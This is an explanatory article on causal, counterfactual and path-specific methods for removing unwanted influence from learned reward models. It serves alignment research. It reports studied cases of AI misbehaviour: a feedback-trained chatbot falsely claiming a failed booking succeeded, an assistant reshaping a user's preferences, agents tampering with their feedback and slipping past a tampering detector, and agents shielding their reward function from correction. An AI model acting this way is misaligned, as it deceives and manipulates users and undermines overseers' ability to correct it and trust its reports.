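# Counterfactual and path-specific methods for removing unwanted influence from learned reward models

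## How a system influences the reward it is given

Many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, learn part of their behaviour by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a rule assigns the action a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward actions more frequent. For some tasks, developers can write the rule directly, for instance by counting the points in a game. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or sound advice, so developers collect human judgements of a system's outputs and fit a statistical model that predicts them. This model, called a learned reward model, scores the system's behaviour. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

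A system can raise its score by doing the task better, but also by padding its answers or changing what the person judging them believes or likes. Counterfactual and path-specific methods model the system's behaviour as affecting the score through several causal paths. They try to reward only the effects that come through the paths the developers want, by estimating what the score would have been if some variable on an unwanted path had taken a different value.

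### Fitting the score and optimising against it

The raw material is usually a set of comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists human annotators, expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as possible sources of these labels. The standard statistical model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each response has a hidden reward r and that the chance of one response beating another is

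P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

The modelled probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 0.9, that response has about a 71% chance. To fit the model, developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The procedure amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

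The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 4.3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt, such as 3.4.

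In the second stage the developers train a policy, the rule by which the system picks its responses, to score well under the fitted model. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the new policy and a reference policy, typically the language model as it stood before this stage. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one scores 0.9 higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 2.5 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 8,100 times as often when β = 0.1.

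The size of the gap between two responses' scores matters as well as its sign, so a correction to a reward model has to get both right. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well under the learned reward while doing badly at what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward, the one used in training, unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering that of the true reward. Across the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Almost any useful reward model is therefore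 hackable in this sense, so the definition is little help in predicting whether a particular training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. Under it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy is hackable if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than under that base policy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, describes how the correlation between score and quality usually fails. Early in training, higher scores tend to go with better work. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

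Careful labelling does not remove the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) stresses that reward models can generalise badly even from correctly labelled data. More labels will not help if the labels are biased. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that if raters tend to favour answers that flatter them, a reward model trained on a larger sample learns the same preference more precisely.

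### Two kinds of unwanted influence

A system can raise its reward without changing the reward model or improving its response. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. One reply gives the time, and another gives the same time after three paragraphs on saucepans and altitude. The reward model scores the second reply higher because longer answers tended to be preferred in its training data. Researchers call a feature like length spurious when it changes the score without making the response better.

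Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this kind of influence in five reward models. For each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions, they produced a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, padded or not. An older model built on the DeBERTa architecture picked the correct answer at a high rate when it was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, showed the opposite bias and could score a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. A developer therefore has to measure whether length raises or lowers a given model's scores. Adding an expression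 of uncertainty to correct answers also reduced the models' accuracy, by 22.6% on average.

The other kind of influence works by changing the person who gives the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) imagines a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continual encouragement to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and is content. Her high rating at the end is sincere, but the standard by which she rates has changed, and a reward model fitted to her later judgements would learn the new standard.

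In Alice's case the system changes a preference, but a system can also change a belief. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, and sometimes to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

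In another setting, modelled on therapy, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The trained model encouraged those users' harmful habits and behaved normally with the rest. A second language model played the users in most of these settings, so the results show that training can produce such strategies when feedback rewards them, but not how many real users would give such feedback.

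*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction. It uses "reward tampering" only for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, including the feedback that trains a reward function, and excludes "gaming" a reward function that stays unchanged. The same behaviour can fall into either category. Flattering a frozen reward model changes a score, while flattering a rater who is still giving feedback changes a judgement that may be used to train the next reward model. Developers who alternate between collecting feedback and training the policy have to deal with both.

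The second kind is hard to rule out by design, because a person has to observe the behaviour before judging it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, diagram this path with one arrow from the system's behaviour to the human and another from the human to the feedback. The path can give the system an incentive to control the human's state even in a single-step interaction, as when someone reads one post and decides whether to "like" it.

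### The score as the outcome of a causal model

Both kinds of influence pass through a mediator, a variable that the behaviour affects and that in turn affects the reward, such as the length of an answer or the preferences of a user. A model of how the variables depend on one another is needed to separate the influence that passes through a mediator from the influence that reaches the reward in other ways. A structural causal model describes these dependencies with one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and independent random noise.

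A small invented example is enough to show the machinery. Let X be the response the system gives, either A or B. Let q be the quality of that response and m its length, each in arbitrary units, and let the reward model compute

r = q + 0.8m + 0.3qm.

Response A has q = 1 and m = 3, so it scores 1 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 4.3. Response B has q = 2 and m = 1, so it scores 2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.4. A is longer and scores higher, even though it is the worse answer. The noise terms are set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple. In a model with noise, each effect below is an average over the noise.

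An intervention replaces the equation for a variable X with a constant x. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the standard notation do(X = x) for this. Under do(m = 2), for example, length no longer depends on which response the system gave, while quality still does. R(A) is the score when the system gives A, and R(A, 2) is the score when the system gives A and an intervention sets the length to 2.

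Let M(B) be the length that results when the system gives response B. Then R(A, M(B)) is the score response A would get if its length were what it would have been under B. This is a nested counterfactual because the answer to one "what if" question supplies a value for another. Statisticians call it a cross-world quantity because it combines two situations that never occur together. No real experiment can observe such a quantity, as *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) points out for the usual case of patients and treatments.

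In the toy model the calculation is easy, because the formula works for any pair of numbers: R(A, M(B)) = 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. With real text, someone would have to rewrite A's content at B's length, or estimate the score that version would have received. Identification theory covers the conditions under which such an estimate is sound.

### Total and direct effects

The definitions now in general use come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001 and builds on earlier work in epidemiology by James Robins and Sander Greenland. Each definition compares a cause with a reference value, here giving A with giving B.

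The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and every path carries the change. Here it is R(A) − R(B) = 4.3 − 3.4 = 0.9. Training on the raw score rewards the system for the total effect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.9 means the reward model predicts that a rater would choose A over B about 71% of the time.

The controlled direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes and an intervention holds the mediator at one chosen value. With m held at 2, A scores 1 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 3.2 and B scores 2 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 4.8, so A scores 1.6 lower. The effect is "direct" only in the sense that it bypasses the chosen mediator, and here it passes through quality.

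The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had under the reference cause. Here that value is B's length, 1, so the effect is R(A, M(B)) − R(B) = 2.1 − 3.4 = −1.3. A again scores lower than B, but by less than in the controlled comparison. The predicted share of raters choosing A falls from 71% to 21%, rather than to 17%.

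Both calculations remove the influence of length, so the disagreement needs an explanation. For any common length m, the difference between the two scores is

R(A, m) − R(B, m) = (1 − 2)(1 + 0.3m) = −(1 + 0.3m).

The term 0.8m cancels because both responses receive it, but 0.3qm remains because it makes a unit of quality worth more in a longer answer.

| Common length m | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B |
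|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 (B's own length) | 2.1 | 3.4 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | −1.6 |
| 3 (A's own length) | 4.3 | 6.2 | −1.9 |

Without the interaction term, the last column would be −1.0 in every row and the two direct effects would be equal. Pearl makes the general point that the direct effect does not depend on the value at which the intermediate variable is held in linear systems, but generally does in nonlinear ones. In the table, the choice of value changes only the size of B's lead. If the interaction were −0.6 instead of 0.3, the choice would also change the winner, with A losing by 0.4 at a length of 1 and winning by 0.2 at a length of 2.

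Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect at a fixed positive dose of aspirin is not zero. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive, since it suits a doctor who will prescribe the same dose of aspirin to everyone. He calls the natural effect descriptive. It suits a manufacturer that wants to know whether the drug would still work if a new formula eliminated the headaches it causes and people otherwise took aspirin as they do now.

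In simple models where nothing confounds the link from cause to mediator or the link from mediator to outcome, the natural direct effect is a weighted average of controlled direct effects. The weights are the probabilities of the mediator's values under the reference cause. Suppose the system's reference behaviour yielded responses of quality 2 whose length was 1 half the time and 3 the other half. The natural direct effect of giving A would then be the average of the controlled direct effects at those lengths, −1.3 and −1.9, which is −1.6. The choice of reference behaviour thus determines the distribution of lengths used in the comparison.

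The indirect effect is the contribution of length itself, and the interaction makes this ambiguous too. A common convention, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) follows, keeps the system's response at A and changes only the length from B's to A's, which gives 4.3 − 2.1 = 2.2. Adding this to the natural direct effect of −1.3 gives the total effect of 0.9. Pearl's formula keeps the response at B and gives it A's length, which yields 6.2 − 3.4 = 2.8. The direct and indirect effects then sum to 1.5, and the 0.6 above the total effect is again the interaction. A developer who reports how much of a score "is due to length" has to state which of the two calculations they used.

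### Effects along chosen paths

Holding a variable fixed blocks every path that runs through it. This often removes wanted influence too, because the same variable can lie on both wanted and unwanted paths. For example, a thorough answer needs more words than a superficial one, and few developers would want to penalise those extra words.

The path-specific effect handles such cases by measuring how the outcome changes when the cause acts only along selected paths. In Pearl's construction, the analyst marks the arrows of the causal graph that belong to the selected paths and then edits each equation. Inputs along marked arrows take their new values, while inputs along unmarked arrows take the values they would have had under the reference cause. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this edited model. A variable may therefore have its new value in one equation and its reference value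 in another, which no intervention on the variable itself could achieve.

Suppose that length in the running example has two sources. Content takes half a unit of length for each unit of quality, and the rest is padding p, so m = 0.5q + p. Response B, with q = 2 and m = 1, has no padding, while response A, with q = 1 and m = 3, has 2.5 units. We can block only the path through padding by giving p its value under B, leaving the path from quality through length open. A's length then becomes 0.5 and its score 1 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.55, so it loses to B by 1.85. It lost by 1.3 when length was blocked altogether. The extra loss of 0.55 arises because A's lower-quality content needs half a unit less length than B's.

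The arithmetic does not show which figure is the right one to train on. Fein and colleagues state that they want length to make no difference to the score once the correctness of the answer is fixed, not that they want to remove its influence everywhere. A stricter developer might demand counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score would stay the same if length alone had been different. In the example, both 0.8 and 0.3 would then have to be zero.

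In Pearl's example of a lawsuit over sex discrimination in hiring, the roles of the direct and indirect paths are reversed. The court objects to the direct path from an applicant's sex to the decision and tolerates the path through qualifications. The graph alone does not show which path is legitimate.

For Alice, the mediator is her attitude to food. Farquhar and colleagues would class it as delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily harm. A developer could block the path from the assistant's behaviour through her preferences to her satisfaction, but would then need another set of preferences to score the outcome. The developer could use, for example, her preferences on the day she asked for help or those she would have developed with a more passive assistant, and over a few years the two could become very different.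 Every method for removing unwanted influence from a learned reward requires the developer to decide which paths from the system's behaviour to its reward are wanted, and what value the variable on a blocked path should take instead.

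## Scoring by the reward that would have been learned under a default policy

The choice of what to put in place of a blocked variable matters most when that variable is the reward function and the system acts while still learning it, because its actions can then influence what it learns. One solution is to score the system by the reward function it would have learned under a default policy, a reference behaviour that the developer picks in advance. The system's actions then affect which outcomes occur, but not how those outcomes are scored.

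### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem. An agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. Given a complete history, a reward-learning process ρ assigns each reward function a probability, P(R | h, ρ).

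This definition covers procedures that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a post that introduces the work, imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. The AI could satisfy the definition by writing either word on the ground and then taking that word as the answer.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. Formally, some rule η must give probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

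P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ, η) P(μ | h, ξ),

where ξ is the agent's prior, its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The agent can find out which environment it is in, and so which reward function applies, but cannot alter the answer.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the average of what it will learn. After a complete history, the agent can average the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its probability. In an unriggable process, every policy gives the same expected value for that average from any point in the interaction. *Learning and manipulating learning* compares this to the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect evidence to push their belief in a particular direction before they see it. The agent can still choose how much to learn when the process is unriggable.

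Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's expected future beliefs about the environment equal its present beliefs, whatever it plans to do.

### Asking a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker's reward function, R_B, is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's, R_D, yields 1. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

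| Child's belief about the parents | Uninfluenceable | Unriggable |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Their answers are independent, and either career is equally likely | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. But if the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

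With independent answers, each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the choice of parent does not shift the average. The process is still influenceable because no single rule η can match both possible lessons in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". η would have to assign R_B to that world with certainty to match what the child learns from the mother, and R_D with certainty to match what it learns from the father.

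A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by one unit under both reward functions.

| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

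Asking the father scores one unit higher in each column. But the child asks the mother, because that leads to R_B and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to R_D and a score of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also show that, for every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the candidate reward functions under which the best policy does. Whether an agent with a riggable process actually sacrifices reward depends on the rewards at stake.

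### Why the weaker condition is not enough

Even when a learning process is unriggable, an agent can reverse which reward function it learns. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards a win by the colour it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which colour it will play. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps them, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

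Unriggability and uninfluenceability nearly coincide if the set of possible environments is large enough. Armstrong and colleagues show that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is best under both.

However, the counterpart may contain strange reward functions. For the child with independent parents, it assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the world where both would say banker, although neither parent recommended that function. It assigns 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D to the worlds where they disagree. If the mother says banker, one world of each kind remains possible, and the two functions average to R_B as required.

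A later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), points out that such a process is unriggable only if the child considers the two kinds of disagreement equally likely. If the child finds one parent's diary, the two probabilities will probably stop being equal, and the child can then gain by choosing whom to ask. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would change the child's expectations of both parents' answers equally.

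### Replacing the real lesson with a hypothetical one

Armstrong and colleagues offer a construction that makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The developer chooses a default policy π and defines a new rule for each environment:

P(R | μ, η_π) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

For each environment, the formula takes the histories that the default policy would produce, applies the original learning rule to each one, and averages the results. The formula does not use the agent's real actions, which affect only the agent's evidence about which environment it is in.

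Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever the paper said an hour ago can only try to find out what it said. If the agent is instead told to maximise whatever the paper will say in an hour, it can write its own reward function there. It gains nothing by writing on the paper if it is told to maximise what the paper would have said in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on.

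The construction is a nested counterfactual with the learned reward function as the mediator. It is a special case of the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues later defined. In the career example with the penalty, a default of asking the mother fixes the reward function at R_B, so the child scores 10 by asking the father and 9 by asking the mother. A default of asking the father fixes it at R_D, and asking the father again scores higher, with 1 compared to 0.

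Armstrong and colleagues tested the original and counterfactual versions on a 4 × 3 grid. The father stood one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother two squares east, a pile of money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money gave a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gave 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracted 0.1 under both. An agent that asked neither parent kept an even mixture of the two reward functions. Under the default policy, the agent would walk east to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's reward function was the one she would name. They trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

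| Parents' answers | What the original agent learned to do | Its score by its own rule | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
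| In agreement | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the original agent could predict the mother's answer, but its rule counted the answer only once she had given it, so it made an unnecessary trip. In the second, it avoided both parents because either one would have replaced a mixture that gave it more reward with R_D. When the answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer.

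These behaviours show what is wrong with the original rule, but the scores are weaker evidence for the counterfactual rule, because Armstrong and colleagues took the mother's answer as correct and the default policy was to ask her. If the default had been to ask the father, the original agent's 5.2 in the third case would have been its true score. The grid was also small enough for the agent to store a value for every action in each of 36 states.

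An uninfluenceable process protects only the choice of reward function. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent whose reward function is certain to be the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot change that function, but it still has a strong reason to drug the teacher to cause smiles. The teacher's state affects the reward both through the function the agent learns and as part of the outcome that function scores, and the counterfactual construction blocks only the first path.

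### The counterfactual update step by step

Everitt and colleagues turn the idea into a planning procedure for an agent whose user can update its reward function. In their running example, a user wants diamonds but no rocks in the goal area of a grid. The implemented reward function, which the agent's program currently computes, rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function to +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The agent can also step on two other squares that flip these signs. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the diamonds and rocks.

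The counterfactual agent evaluates each policy it might follow in four steps.

1. It predicts a trajectory: the states the policy would bring about, the actions it would take, and the reward functions its program would hold along the way.
2. It treats the whole sequence, past and predicted, as evidence about what the user intends, and uses Bayes' rule to draw a sample of the intended reward function.
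3. It returns to the initial state, supposes that the user has this intention and that a fixed safe policy chose every action, and simulates the updates the user would have made. These updates give a series of counterfactual reward functions.
4. It adds up the rewards that the counterfactual functions give to the states predicted in step 1.

The score is the sum over future times i of R(S_i; Θ̃_i), where the state S_i comes from the policy under evaluation and the reward function Θ̃_i comes from the safe policy. The agent can repeat the steps many times, average each policy's scores, and follow the policy with the highest average.

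Suppose the safe policy walks to the user and stays there, so the simulated user makes the correction. An agent that flipped both signs to +1 and delivered one diamond and one rock would receive 2 per time step from the implemented function. The counterfactual function assigns that outcome 1 − 1 = 0 and assigns 1 to delivering the diamond alone, so flipping the signs no longer helps.

Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has only one remaining reason to influence its implemented reward function: to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The result requires the implemented function to affect the world only through the agent's actions, to carry no information about how the world changes, and to score states of the world without regard to later reward functions. These conditions can fail, since an agent might, for instance, alter its reward function to convince others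 that it will cooperate. Even the remaining incentive can be dangerous, because an agent could forcibly interrogate its user to learn more.

### What the agent has to model

The procedure needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a prior over what the user might intend, and a model of the feedback a user with a given intention would give in each situation. The feedback model has to be accurate both in the real world and in the world the safe policy would have produced.

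Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual reward function if the mechanisms behind it are learnable, stable and the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. They see this as an advantage over inferring the user's intention directly and optimising that. Direct inference requires the designer to specify how feedback depends on intention, because intention never appears in the data. The advantage looks smaller in their pseudo-code, which also takes as inputs a prior over intentions and a model of behaviour given those intentions.

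An error in the feedback model can bring back the influence the method was meant to remove. Suppose the agent accidentally steps on the square that makes rocks valuable, and its model leads it to attribute the change to the user. In step 2 it infers that the user wants rocks, and in step 3 its simulated user rewards them. The safe policy doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the agent's model of the user.

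A worse failure is possible if developers build the prediction and inference models separately. The prediction model may correctly predict that stepping on the square will change the reward function, while the inference model treats the change as evidence of what the user wants. The agent can then raise the score by stepping on the square. The guarantee therefore depends on both models attributing each change to the same source, whether the user or the agent.

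### Keeping the current reward function

Current-reward-function optimisation does not require simulating a user. At each moment, the agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function and ignores how later versions would score them. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The method resembles a controlled direct effect because it holds the reward function at its current value, while the counterfactual method resembles a natural direct effect.

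The agent's behaviour depends on whether it plans for possible changes to its reward function. An agent that does so expects its later self to pursue a different goal, and it can better achieve its current goal by preventing the change. It therefore protects its reward function from correction as well as corruption. In the diamond grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks.

The other version plans as if it would keep optimising its current reward function for the rest of the task, so it has no reason to seek or avoid an update. In the diamond grid, it passes the user in the course of its work, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, provided the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states. This is a stronger guarantee than the counterfactual method's,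 which leaves an incentive to gather information.

An agent that looks only at its current reward function does not prepare for corrections, so it may take an action that scores poorly under the reward function it has after the next update. A counterfactual agent that is unsure what the user will want can keep several options open.

### Rating actions the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change how the agent collects feedback. A supervisor rates how desirable an action is, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected rating at each step. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and updates its policy using that rating.

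To see why this helps, suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor honestly rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor honestly rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. An agent rated on the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering.

If the agent instead draws the two actions separately, with equal chances of working and tampering, half of all ratings include the extra 10, whichever action they are about. Ratings then average 6 for working and 5 for tampering. This difference of 1 is the same as the difference between the honest ratings, so training favours working.

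In general, let k be the action the agent asks about in state s, δ(s, k) its honest rating and c the corruption. For a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly in the direction that raises expected reward, the expected update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)].

Because c depends on the action taken and k is drawn independently of that action, the corruption adds E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] to the expected update. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to one. The expected update is therefore the same as without corruption.

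Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that represents feedback by the distance between two blocks. The agent's task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door, but it could also change the feedback it received by moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampered with if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

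| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

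The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly indicates how often tampering happens by accident. Most of the improvement over standard training came with the switch to approval optimised one step at a time. Those agents used the blocks when they came across them but did not go looking for them. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half.

The detector failed even though it had caught every case of tampering by a standard agent held out from its training. The new agent learned to escape detection by moving each block a little at a time.

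Each result averages only two training runs, and the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. The experiment supports the claim about incentives but does not show whether people could supply enough accurate ratings. Rating an action that never happened may also be harder, because the supervisor has to imagine its consequences.

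The mathematical guarantee assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. Their counterexample is "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings in particular. Alice's assistant may take such actions. If soothing replies lead her to value comfort over healthy eating, her later ratings of soothing replies will rise more than her ratings of encouragement, and drawing the two actions independently does not cancel that difference.

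### What a default policy leaves out

The counterfactual method can discard useful feedback. Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping a human involved in training is attractive partly because the human can correct the reward function when the agent finds an exploit. A safe policy might never find the exploit, so the simulated user would have no reason to make the correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

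Suppose the agent in the diamond grid starts breaking the user's furniture to reach diamonds faster, and the user responds by adding a penalty for damage. Under the safe policy, the agent stands beside the user and breaks nothing, so the simulated user adds no penalty. Step 2 may correctly infer that the user dislikes damage, but this affects the reward function learned in step 3 only if the simulated user would have expressed it. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation would adopt the penalty as soon as the user added it. Decoupled approval would also keep the information, because it collects ratings in the states the agent actually reaches.

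The agent can also learn too little from a default policy. In the career grid, a default that walked into a wall without asking either parent would always leave the reward function at an even mixture. The counterfactual agent would then go straight for the money, even if both parents were certain to say "doctor". The learning process would be uninfluenceable, but the agent would learn nothing about which career to choose. The agent can learn more from a default that seeks out feedback, but such a default also gives it more contact with the user and so more chance to influence what is learned in the simulation.

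The developer has to settle much of this before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping some control by having the agent use a counterfactual learning process but plan as if that process will never change, so it has no reason to resist a change. If the simulated lessons go wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function.

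## Path-specific objectives and the natural distribution

A counterfactual reward function protects only the standard used to score an agent, so the agent can still influence what that standard measures, such as a teacher's smiles. Farquhar and colleagues extend the counterfactual idea from the reward function to any part of the environment that a developer wants to protect. Their path-specific objective rewards an action for its effects, except those that pass through the protected part. It does this by scoring the action as though that part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

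### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the environment at each time step into a robust state, S, and a delicate state, Z. Developers can write a reasonable reward for the robust state. The delicate state is subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence can easily harm it. One of their examples of a delicate state is a person's political beliefs.

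A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with political views, or they may have one that nobody trusts the developers to write down. Sometimes the right reward is clear but unenforceable. For example, if Z is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that alters it may also delete the penalty for doing so. The law can also rule out a reward, since rewarding a trading system for moving a market price could amount to market manipulation. Finally, designers may want to keep roles separate, just as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

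Leaving Z out of the reward does not solve the problem, because the agent can still gain by changing Z if Z affects S and the reward depends on S.

Removing the agent's reason to change Z makes the agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change Z is unlikely to do harm by influencing it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. Their method suits systems that withstand accidents but not attacks, a distinction they borrow from computer security. For example, making a user type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a code repository prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop a malicious user.

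The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and others influence them in many directions. A single harmful example can show that a state is unstable, but proving stability remains an open problem.

### Incentives to control a variable

In the main worked example, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It can walk the long way round, take a short path that a person is blocking, or push the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

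| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

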